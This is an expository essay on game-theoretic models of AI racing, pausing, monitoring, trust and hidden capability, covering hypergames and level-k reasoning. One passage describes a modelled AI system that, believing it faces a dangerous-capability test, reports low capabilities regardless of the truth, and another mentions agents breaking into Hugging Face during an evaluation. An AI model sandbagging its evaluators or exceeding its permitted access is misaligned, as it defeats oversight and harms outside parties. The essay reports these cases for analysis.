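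Talk can help as well, although Aumann's argument about the two hunters suggests that everyone would send whatever message was most likely to make the rival hold back. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the message depends on the government's type, and they explain it using three types. A very tough government always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will. A fairly tough one wants above all to do the same as its rival. The first two types send a conciliatory message, which makes the rival least likely to arm but leaves some doubt about what it will do. The fairly tough type sends an aggressive message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt. Because this message identifies the types most likely to spread fear, the others have less to fear. If very tough governments are rare enough, talk cuts the probability of an arms race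 from one to nearly zero.

This result holds only if the rival would rather not race. If striking first brings a large advantage, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and talk is useless. Talk also cannot help if the danger is a false alarm from a faulty warning system. Baliga and Sjöström's historical cases are mixed. In 1912 Britain proposed a pause in building battleships, but Germany took an aggressive stance and the naval race went on. A 1935 agreement limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British, but Hitler never intended to respect it. The 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union may have been sincere on both sides. A rival like Hitler's Germany would send the same message as a normal government, so the benefit of talk depends on such rivals being rare, and talk alone cannot show whether they are.

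In a 2010 paper on deterrence, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel compare rivals who have common knowledge of the payoffs with rivals who each privately assess them slightly differently. They distinguish two motives for attacking, the wish to exploit a peaceful rival and the fear of being caught unprepared. Larger stocks of weapons make attacking less attractive, so under common knowledge they make peace easier to sustain. But they also make it worse to be the victim of a surprise attack, so when assessments are private they can make peace harder to sustain.

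The release game has the same feature. Suppose both developers acquire tools for damaging each other's products, so that a lone releaser loses 1 to retaliation and a developer that waits alone loses 2. If t is common knowledge, the tools raise the highest t at which waiting together is an equilibrium from 4 to 5. If each developer instead estimates t with a small private error, waiting at the cutoff is worth (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and releasing is worth t − 1, so the cutoff falls from 2.5 to 2. An analyst who assumed common knowledge would conclude that the tools deter release, but they would make release more likely if the developers were each relying on their own estimates.

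Announcing the payoffs precisely and publicly would move the developers from private estimates towards common knowledge. In the original game, this makes waiting possible when t is between 2.5 and 4. When t is between 1 and 2.5, however, small private errors had guaranteed that both developers would wait, and a precise announcement makes joint release an equilibrium too. A regulator that published an estimate of 2 to reassure everyone would lose that guarantee and have to rely on the developers still expecting each other to wait.

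## Watching a rival: speed of detection and trust

In the games so far, each player chose once and learned afterwards what its rival had done. In a long race, players can watch each other. If one stops, the other can see it and stop too, which might let two players wait when both want to but cannot rely on each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race of this kind between two firms. Each firm improves its technology at the same constant speed until it stops, and it can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which this happens (the *hazard*) depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology (the *frontier*). Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from their technology.

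The model describes development. It applies to deployment if each advance puts a more capable system into use and the main danger comes from the new deployment rather than from systems already running.

### How far two firms go when each can see the other

A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares the rate at which its profits would grow with the hazard, the rate at which it risks losing everything. If it assumes that its rival is about to stop, it will go on until the hazard reaches the growth rate of its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the frontier past that point.

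In one of their examples, a firm with technology x and a rival at y earns a prize proportional to e^(βx), multiplied by a market share of e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy)). The parameter γ measures how strongly market share depends on relative position. When the firms are level, advancing raises a firm's profits at the rate β + γ/2, where β comes from the growing prize and γ/2 from customers taken from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at the rate κ. It catches up with profit growth at

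T = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/0.2).

With β = 0.3 and κ = 0.4, the bound is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 time units, if γ = 1. If γ = 0, so that the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, the bound is ln(1.5)/0.4, or about 1.0. The cumulative chance of a disaster is 78 percent by the time the firms reach 3.5, and 22 percent by the time they reach 1.0.

Observation enforces the bound because a firm that stops at 3.5 knows what its rival will do next. Once the rival sees the stop, its profits would grow no faster than the hazard if it continued, so it stops too. Stopping at 3.5 therefore gives a firm the payoff from a joint stop, which is better than anything it could get by going on. In the release game, A had to guess whether B would wait, but here A can give B a reason to stop by visibly stopping first.

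Even with perfect observation, the firms advance further than they would if they chose together. If they could sign a binding agreement on a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0 even when γ = 1, because neither gains market share when both advance at the same speed. Without such an agreement, a plan to stop at 1.0 fails because either firm would profit by carrying on alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier always gets at least as far as a firm would go if its rival never advanced, which is about 1.9 in this example. In the equilibrium they calculate for γ = 1, both firms go to 3.5.

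Between 1.0 and 3.5, both firms prefer a joint stop to continuing, but neither would immediately stop if it saw the other stop. This matters for interpreting what the heads of AI companies say. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the example, a firm would say this at any point after 1.0, but it would answer a rival's stop with its own only after 3.5. Before then, the firms need a third party to bind them both, such as the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, that body would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

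### When a stop takes time to notice

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped racing. Fudenberg and Koh call how quickly this news arrives *transparency*. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

During the delay, the firm that stops first loses profits because its technology stands still while its rival's improves. It also still faces the hazard, because its rival is still advancing the frontier. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing until disaster strikes.

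To show how long that is, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler race. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b = 0.25. The hazard is constant at λ = 1, and the firm discounts profits at r = 0.1. A firm that knew its rival had stopped would stop too, because λ is greater than a. With perfect observation, both stop at the outset. If news of a stop arrives at rate ω, the average delay is 1/ω. The table gives a firm's payoff per unit of current profit.

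| Course of play | Payoff | Value when the average delay is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| J: both stop now | 1/r | 10.0 |
| W: the rival stops now and the firm stops when it finds out | (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ − a)) | 5.5 |
| F: the firm stops now and the rival stops when it finds out | U + ω(J − U)/(ω + r + λ + b) | 3.2 |
| R: both race forever | 1/(r + λ − a + b) | 1.2 |
| U: the firm stops now and the rival never does | 1/(r + λ + b) | 0.7 |

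Stopping first is better than racing forever when F is greater than R, which happens when ω is greater than ra/(λ − a + b) = 1/15. If detection takes longer than 15 time units on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, although stopping together is one too. At this hazard a disaster comes after one unit on average, so detection would have to be very slow for racing forever to be an equilibrium. In a milder race, with λ = 0.55, the limit falls from 15 units to 6.

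If detection is faster than the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still rather stop second than first, for a payoff of 5.5 instead of 3.2, so both may keep racing for a while, each waiting for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that this wait cannot last long when detection is fast, because the advantage of stopping second shrinks as the delay gets shorter, while every moment of joint racing reduces both firms' value by a fixed share. Under some further conditions on the payoffs, the expected distance by which the frontier overshoots the bound is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

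If every firm promises to slow down only after its rivals have, no firm ever slows down. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it one that "never has to be kept" because at least one rival would refuse. Such a promise still gives a rival that believes it more reason to slow down first, but it takes effect only if some firm does so and the others notice.

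Anthropic went first in a small way on 30 November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay did not depend on what rivals did. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

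Rivals would find this delay hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But a prospectus reports a decision some time after the company has made it, and a rival could not learn from it that training had quietly resumed.

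OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far an AI system could exceed human intelligence. The proposal may be useful, but Anthropic cannot tell from it whether OpenAI has slowed down.

### A rival that may never stop

The argument so far assumes that both firms are rational and that each is certain the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is rational with probability p, which they call *trust*, and is otherwise a type that never stops, much like the committed releaser. The results are easiest to state using the odds, p/(1 − p), and the payoffs in the last table.

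Suppose two rational firms plan to stop together now. A firm that keeps the plan gets J if its rival is rational and U if it is not. It could instead keep racing and stop only once it has confirmed that its rival did. It would then get W from a rational rival and R from one that never stops. Keeping the plan is at least as good when

odds × (J − W) ≥ R − U.

If the average delay is 2, this requires odds of at least 0.096, so p must be at least 8.7 percent.

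Stopping first, with no agreed date, is more demanding. The firm gets F from a rational rival and U from one that never stops, compared with R from racing forever. It is willing to stop when

odds × (F − R) ≥ R − U,

which requires odds of 0.21, or a p of 17.4 percent.

These thresholds divide trust into three zones. If p is below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. From 8.7 to 17.4 percent, stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17.4 percent, stopping together is still an equilibrium, and in any other equilibrium the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, this upper limit is about 4 percent.

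The trust required here is low because the disaster is so likely and harmful. The paper's trust section also assumes that r exceeds a − b. The numbers in its example do not satisfy this assumption, but the threshold formulas do not depend on it. Raising r to 0.3 satisfies the assumption and raises the thresholds to 19 and 47 percent, so less patient firms need much more trust.

Faster detection moves the two thresholds in opposite directions.

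| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for confirmation less risky, which undermines an agreement to stop on a fixed date. If detection is slow, a firm that secretly races past the agreed date runs a large risk of disaster before it learns that its rival has kept the agreement. Faster detection reduces that risk, so each firm can wait to see whether the other has stopped before stopping itself.

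Suppose both firms have a p of 8.3 percent. If the average detection delay is 4, they can stop together in equilibrium. At a delay of 2, this equilibrium disappears and the firms race to disaster. At 0.5, a firm is barely willing to stop first, because two rational firms may still race forever up to 90 percent of the time. Even instant detection lowers this limit only to 30 percent. If p is below 4.7 percent, no improvement in monitoring can help.

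Two wary rivals with an agreed date and slow inspections might therefore be worse off if inspections became slightly faster, unless their trust grew at the same time. In this example, the effect occurs only in a narrow range of low trust, and nobody has measured p for any real pair of rivals. The result is thus a reason to check the effect of partial measures rather than to avoid them.

Bessent's remark that the Chinese "won't pause" implies a p close to zero, and if both governments think this way, better monitoring won't stop the race. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is also pessimistic about companies. It contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep genetic research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks, with Boeing's concealment of the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. These cases suggest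 that p depends on how much money is at stake, but two cases cannot show what p is for AI.

The agreements between the United States and China have so far done little to help either country detect what the other is doing. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel might keep an accident from looking like an attack, which would be valuable, but it would not show either side that the other had slowed down unless they chose to use it for that too. In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, Bessent said. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Without a written agreement, each side is unsure what would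 count as a breach, and outsiders can rarely see how a military command makes its decisions.

### Pausing, resuming and hidden capability

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can resume after a pause, as real companies can. Each firm's speed can be anything from 0 to 1, safety research advances at a constant speed g below 1, and the hazard continues during a pause until safety has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing, pacing or both can be equilibria, and that exact limits on the hazard separate these three cases.

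Suppose again that a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a and its rival's lowers them at rate b, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Starting level with safety, two firms that pace, which means advancing together at speed g, each get 1/(r − g(a − b)) per unit of initial profit. If they race instead, each gets 1/(r − (a − b) + λ). Pacing is at least as good when

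λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

Below this limit, pacing can't last, because either firm could get at least the racing payoff by racing alone. Always racing stops being an equilibrium when λ is above (1 − g)a. A leader whose rival always races could then gain by holding its technology at the safety line for a while, because it would avoid a hazard of λ and give up profit growth of only (1 − g)a.

Faster safety research lowers both limits, because a firm loses less growth by keeping to the safety line when the line moves faster. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both limits, so a less dangerous technology is enough to sustain pacing.

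Being able to resume also makes it less risky to test a rival's intentions. In one of the paper's examples, a leader with a small lead is exactly at the safety line. It gets 0.345 per unit of initial profit if it races at once, and 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race after all. By the same formulas, it gets 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing after catching up. The leader risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it should slow down if it thinks there is at least about a 17 percent chance that the rival will pace. Anthropic's six-week delay is more like this kind of test than like the permanent stop in "Racing to Ruin". The test works only if the leader can see what its rival does after catching up.

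A leader prefers to race on rather than pause when safety is far behind the frontier, because waiting for safety to catch up means a long exposure to the hazard with no growth. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capabilities have pulled far ahead of safety.

All of this assumes that firms see each other's capabilities immediately. Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between internal and public capability as a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it publicly. They cite a May 2026 METR report, a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents that companies deploy internally, as a source for this gap. The resulting hidden lead is (1 − g)L. It makes pacing harder to sustain, and a rival cannot remove it by starting to race once it finds out.

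Pacing can last only if racing in secret isn't worthwhile. With illustrative yearly rates of a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and r = 0.25, and safety research at half speed, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last.

| Disaster rate per year when the frontier is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 5 months |
| 0.12 | 11 months |
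| 0.15 | 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

The lag matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to support pacing. A small change in the estimated hazard can then shift the tolerable lag from zero to several months.

A developer that holds back a finished model for testing is being cautious by waiting, in the sense of the release game, but it also lengthens the lag. A rival that sees no release cannot tell whether the developer is being careful or building a hidden lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. During those four months, a rival with no other source of information would have underestimated Anthropic's capabilities.

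Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators. The evaluators would need to report capability levels quickly, and rivals would need to receive the reports. An assessment that appears months later with the key figures redacted barely shortens the detection lag.

"Pacing the Frontier," a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies, addressed the same need. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The request is useful because, in these models, a firm that wants to slow down and believes its rivals do too may still race if it cannot quickly see what they are doing.

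The model assumes that a hidden capability creates neither profits nor danger until deployment. Neither assumption fits current AI companies well, and correcting them would have opposite effects on the incentive to race. Models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If a firm racing in secret faced this danger from the beginning, racing would be less attractive and pacing could survive longer lags.

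The model also limits every firm to the same top speed, but a company can use a hidden AI model to develop the next one faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, according to WPXI. If hidden models speed up research, doubling the lag more than doubles the lead, and secrecy does more damage to pacing than the table suggests.

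Anthropic has introduced a waiting period for its own research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. A long wait would limit how much a laboratory could use a hidden lead to extend that lead, and would give outsiders time to learn that the model exists. But as Tech Trenches points out, the company itself decides what counts as capability research, and safety research is exempt. A rival would have to see inside the company to know whether it was keeping the rule.

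### More firms, unequal firms and an uncertain hazard

Both papers have two identical firms that know exactly how dangerous the technology is.

With perfect observation, the upper bound in "Racing to Ruin" holds for any number of firms. Each firm that stops at the bound knows that the others will see it stop and that the next one will reason the same way, until the last firm has no reason to continue alone. But a firm needs more trust in each rival when it has more rivals, because the most advanced firm determines the hazard and a single firm that never stops can keep it going. In the earlier example, a firm with one rival needs to be 17.4 percent sure that the rival is rational. With four rivals and the same payoffs, it would need to be that sure that all four are rational, which means being about 65 percent sure of each if they are independent. The number of companies and countries at the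 frontier therefore strongly affects whether a pause is possible.

In the model in "Cooperating against Catastrophe", the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, even when both firms are cooperating, and only the leader slows down. Observers could easily misread this as the follower exploiting the leader's restraint, because a follower that intends to overtake looks exactly the same until it draws level. Amodei puts US companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He seems unlikely to let such a follower close the gap. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while using export controls to preserve the lead, whereas the model's pacing equilibrium requires the leader to give up its lead.

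The least realistic assumption is that the hazard is known, because nobody can currently estimate the hazard of advanced AI to within a factor of two. In the market share example with γ = 1, a firm that thought the initial hazard was 0.1 instead of 0.2 would put the bound at 5.2 instead of 3.5.

What happens to the hazard after a stop matters as much as its size. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant of "Racing to Ruin" in which the danger from existing technology never goes away. A firm then faces the current hazard whether or not it stops, so it stops only when going further would make the hazard grow fast enough. The condition becomes

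growth rate of profits ≤ (rate of increase of the hazard)/(r + hazard).

In the market share example, the right-hand side is always below κ = 0.4, while profits grow at 0.8 when γ = 1, so the firms would never want to stop, however dangerous the technology became. A uniformly higher hazard gives firms even less reason to stop, because a firm that already expects to lose everything soon has less to protect.

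How well the original model applies to deployment depends on how long a released system stays dangerous. If most of the danger comes in the first weeks, while developers are still finding the system's flaws, the model is a reasonable guide, and rivals who can watch each other have a natural point at which to stop releasing systems. If attackers can copy a system and use it indefinitely, stopping further releases leaves most of the existing danger in place, and each developer has less reason to hold back the next one.

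## Players who see different games, and the limits of strategic reasoning

Almost every model so far makes two assumptions that may not hold for real developers and governments. The first is that the players agree on the list of games they could be playing. A may doubt whether B is ordinary or committed, but both have the same two possibilities in mind, and each knows that the other does. The second is that players follow a chain of reasoning to its end, however long it is.

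### When each side sees its own game

In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced the *hypergame*, a model of players who are playing different games without knowing it. The simplest hypergame consists of a list of players and, for each one, a complete game containing the players, actions and preferences as that player sees them. Each player assumes its own version is common knowledge, so only an outside analyst sees them all. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015) write in *Hypergame Theory* that a player may be wrong about the others' preferences, the actions open to them or who is taking part. A rival's sensible decision can therefore look irrational to that player.

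*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who does not realise that scissors is allowed. That player will keep choosing paper, which never loses in the game they see, and will keep losing to scissors. The survey compares this with a well-known hypergame study of the fall of France in 1940, in which the game as the French saw it did not include a German thrust through the Ardennes. A developer that thinks of deployment only as public release could similarly overlook a rival's internal use of a model.

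Misjudged preferences can do as much damage as missing actions. Suppose A sees the release game as it really is, with both developers preferring to wait together. B has its own payoffs right but thinks A gains most by releasing alone. B's version of the game is then:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this version, A does better by releasing, regardless of what B does. B therefore expects A to release, and releases too. As before, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to wait.

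If A is less confident than that, both release and get 2. B predicted that A would release, and A did, so B sees no reason to change its mind about what A wants. A doesn't change its mind either, because it assumes that both wanted to wait but didn't trust each other. A is right about the payoffs, but it may try to reassure B by announcing that it will wait next time, which won't work. B thinks A is playing a prisoner's dilemma, so it ignores the announcement as cheap talk. A may then conclude that B was never interested in waiting.

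If A is more confident and waits, it gets 0 while B releases alone and gets 3. This time the outcome surprises both developers. B thought A would never wait, so it might realise its mistake, or it might decide that A's model wasn't ready. A expected B to wait, and may now conclude that B gains most by releasing alone. If A concludes this and B decides that A's model wasn't ready, each has the same wrong idea about the other, and both will release from then on.

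Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen (2015), in *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames*, analyse a two-sided misunderstanding of this kind. In their example, a husband and wife both want a more romantic life, but each thinks the other would rather not bother. Their true preferences rank the four outcomes in the same order as the release game does. But in the game each spouse believes they are playing, the only equilibrium is for neither to make an effort, so neither does, and each sees the other behave as expected. Sasaki and colleagues assume that people revise their picture of a game only when an outcome surprises them, so a mistake that produces no surprises can last indefinitely. Sasaki and Kijima also study such lasting mistakes in an earlier paper, *Preservation of Misperceptions*.

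Their way out is for one spouse to try something new, such as buying roses, without first working out what the other wants. In the release game, A can likewise wait once and see what happens. A loses 2 points by doing so, since it gets 0 instead of 2. If this persuades B to wait from then on, A gains 2 points at every later release. With n releases still to come, the experiment is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/n, so with five to come the chance must be above 20 percent. This calculation leaves out customers that A would lose for good. The experiment also fails if B prefers to release alone whatever it thinks of A. And B has to notice that A waited by choice, which is hard to tell from the outside.

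The literature uses the term "hyper Nash equilibrium" in two ways. In the looser sense, each player picks an action that belongs to some equilibrium of its own version of the game. Joint release qualifies, and so does the outcome where A waits and B releases. Trencsenyi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the outcome to be an equilibrium in every player's version, and only joint release meets this requirement.

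They call this situation a *first-level* hypergame, because neither player realises that the other sees a different game. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player does. A third-level hypergame adds beliefs about what another player believes about someone's game. Moving up a level does not help A immediately. If A learns B's version of the game, it can predict that B will release, so it releases too. But A now knows that B has misjudged A's payoffs, and that a promise to wait won't correct this.

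Nearly all of this work explains conflicts after the event or builds possible accounts of them. Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, offered several simple models of the arms race, each based on different perceptions that might explain the states' behaviour. When several hypergames fit the same history, an analyst cannot tell from that history which one the players were in. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 later applications, in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics, and found that practical systems often use simplified versions of the theory.

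### How this differs from private information

With ordinary private information, B would assign a probability to each type A might be, and A would know that B was uncertain. In the hypergame, B has no doubt about A's type, and A doesn't realize that its type could be in question.

In *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, Sasaki and Kijima (2012) show that one can nevertheless rewrite any simple hypergame in Harsanyi's form. Every player gets one type for each version of the game. A player whose type belongs to one version is certain that the other players' types belong to it too. If a version leaves out an action, the rewritten game includes the action but gives it a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. If a version leaves out a player, that player's only action is not to take part. They prove that the hyper Nash equilibria, in the looser sense, match what the players' actual types do in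 the Bayesian Nash equilibria of the rewritten game.

In the release example, this produces two types of each developer, the real one and the one the other developer imagines. Each real developer is certain that it faces the imagined version of the other, so both give zero probability to the actual pairing. No common prior can produce such beliefs, so the rewritten game lacks the consistency that Harsanyi assumed in most of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*.

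The difference matters when B gets new evidence. Suppose B is 99 percent sure that A has the payoffs in B's table and gives a 1 percent chance to the true ones. If B then sees A deliberately wait, Bayes' rule makes B certain of the true payoffs, because only an A with those payoffs would have waited. If B had given them no chance at all, Bayes' rule wouldn't determine what B believes next. Rewriting the hypergame also blurs the difference between an action a player has rejected and one it has never thought of. As Sasaki and Kijima point out, a player who is surprised by a new action may decide that it was a good idea, whereas in the rewritten game it would still count as a terrible one.

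Signalling becomes harder too. A will not accept a loss to admit evaluators if it doesn't know that B has the wrong idea about it. Suppose A does find out, and B comes to accept that A might be ordinary. A developer with the payoffs that B fears would gain 3 by passing for an ordinary one, getting 5 instead of 2, while an ordinary A gains only 2 by being believed. Any loss large enough to deter the bluffer would therefore also deter the ordinary developer, so only the chance of exposure can separate them. If admitting evaluators lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, they must expose more than five in six bluffs to deter bluffing. When B feared a committed releaser, exposing more than half was enough.

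### Influence diagrams for players who disagree

In the simplest hypergame, each player is certain that one particular game is being played, and everyone moves once. At the AAMAS conference in 2025, Foxabbott and colleagues presented a more flexible way to describe players' disagreements about the game. They start from the *multi-agent influence diagram*, which represents a game as a network with a node for each chance event, decision and payoff. Arrows show which events affect others and what each player sees before deciding. The standard version assumes that every player knows the diagram and knows that it is correct.

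Their *incomplete-information* version replaces the single diagram with a set of "subjective" ones. Each member of the set consists of a diagram and, for each player, a probability distribution over the set. One member describes the real situation. Because the members contain beliefs about each other, a small set can represent an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. The players can be unsure which game they are in, they can move in sequence, and their beliefs don't have to come from a common prior. The main restriction is that each player must know its own beliefs.

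The paper's example gives numbers for the honesty test mentioned earlier, in which a human evaluates an AI system. The system has a 10 percent chance of having high capabilities and otherwise has low ones. It reports high or low capabilities, and the human decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the system's true capabilities and cares whether the report is honest. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

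The system thinks it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. It believes that the human cannot see what it can do, and that the human gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one. It therefore always reports low capabilities. In the game it has in mind, the human learns nothing from the report but deploys anyway, because deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. In the real game, the human sees a capable system claim to be weak and refuses to deploy it. The human would have deployed the system if it had been honest. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either diagram taken alone, so an analyst who used only one of them would miss it.

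Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium if the set of diagrams is finite, every variable in them has finitely many values, and the players remember everything they have seen and done. They then argue that this equilibrium is often unrealistic. It requires each player to respond as well as possible given its own beliefs about the game. But the human gives zero probability to the game the system believes it is playing, so the equilibrium allows the human to do anything in that game, including act at random. The system would then have to expect random behaviour from a human it believes to be rational.

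Their alternative, the *recursive best response*, cuts the hierarchy off at a finite depth. The analyst assumes how one player behaves at the lowest level, works out the other player's best response, substitutes it for that player's beliefs, and repeats this one level higher until the real players have a policy. In the example, the lowest-level assumption is that the system reports honestly. The human the system imagines would then deploy only after a report of low capabilities. The system therefore reports low capabilities, and the real human, who foresees this, deploys only if the report is true.

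This gives a sensible answer for the honesty test, but the method needs a starting assumption, and in the release game that assumption determines the answer. Each developer's best response is to do what the other does, so if the analyst starts by assuming that a developer waits, every further level of reasoning also predicts waiting. The same is true of releasing.

### How many steps people take

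Experimental economists have built similar models from the behaviour of real people. In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel published experiments in which students, in groups of 15 to 18, each chose a number from 0 to 100. In one version, the prize went to whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so guessing higher makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 67, it makes no sense to guess above 44, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. In the first round the students' average was about 37, and many guesses were close to 33 or 22.

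*Level-k* models explain these clusters. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, usually at random, so level-0 choices average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and chooses 22.

In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a refinement called the *cognitive hierarchy* model. A player who takes k steps thinks the others are a mixture of all the lower types, in their true proportions, rather than all exactly one step behind. The share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula whose only parameter is the average number of steps. Camerer and his co-authors found that an average of 1.5 fits the data from many different games. At that average, about 22 percent of people take no steps, 33 percent take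 one, 25 percent take two and 19 percent take more.

In a large group playing the number game, this model predicts guesses of 33 from players who reason one step, 27 from those who reason two and 24 from those who reason three. The average guess is between 33 and 34, so the winning number is about 22. A player who reasoned without limit, and assumed that everybody else did too, would guess 0 and lose, because winning requires judging correctly how far the others will reason.

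When these models are applied to deployment, the starting assumption again matters more than the number of steps. In the earlier example of fear spreading among developers with private values of t between 1 and 4.03, unlimited reasoning makes all of them release. If a level-0 developer always waits, only about 3 percent release at level 3, because fear has had just three steps to spread. If a level-0 developer is equally likely to wait or release, about 51 percent release at level 1 and hardly more at level 3. Experiments that measure only how deeply people reason cannot show which forecast is right.

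With one rival, level-1 reasoning about a random opponent is the same as the shortcut described earlier for global games, so it gives the same cutoff of 2.5.

A guess in the number game is also ambiguous. Someone who picks 22 may be unable to think any further, may think that the others can't, or may be choosing at random. In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Terri Kneeland (2015) used games that require fewer assumptions about how people behave when they stop reasoning. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on its own choice and the next player's. The fourth player has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Subjects played every position in two versions of the game, which differed only in the fourth player's payoffs.

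A subject in the third position who expects the fourth player to be rational should react to that difference. To react in the second position, a subject must believe that the third player expects the fourth to be rational, and the first position adds one more layer of belief. Someone who does not reason that far sees no relevant change and chooses the same action in both versions. Kneeland estimated that 93 percent of her subjects were rational, 71 percent were rational and believed others to be, about 44 percent went at least one order higher, and 22 percent at least two orders higher. Arguments that need only two steps may therefore describe many people, while the e-mail game and the longer chains of fear require more steps than most people take.

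Depth of reasoning can matter most when the two sides differ in it. In the models that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, a player can represent only opponents that reason less deeply than it does. It therefore misreads the intentions of a deeper opponent, and that opponent can shape its beliefs and exploit it. As a defence, they propose that the player keep checking whether the opponent's behaviour matches its expectations. If it doesn't, the player stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and acts defensively, for example by turning down offers it would normally accept. This reduced exploitation in their simulations, which used artificial players rather than people. A check that is too sensitive would flag deception where there is none, and a developer that used one might treat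 a rival's harmless change of schedule as deception.

### People and language models

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov, 2025) repeated a series of classic number-guessing experiments with language models in place of human players. The prompts described groups of opponents with different levels of sophistication, and the models generally adjusted their guesses accordingly. But most models guessed lower than people had in the same situations. Such guesses are too low to win against real people, because they would win only if the opponents took more steps of reasoning than most people do.

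None of the models consistently recognised that in a two-player version of the game, 0 can never lose, whatever the opponent chooses, because the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well solve the two-player game. But better reasoning alone would not correct the tendency to overestimate people, since the most thorough analysis of the game leads to 0, and the system also has to know how people behave.

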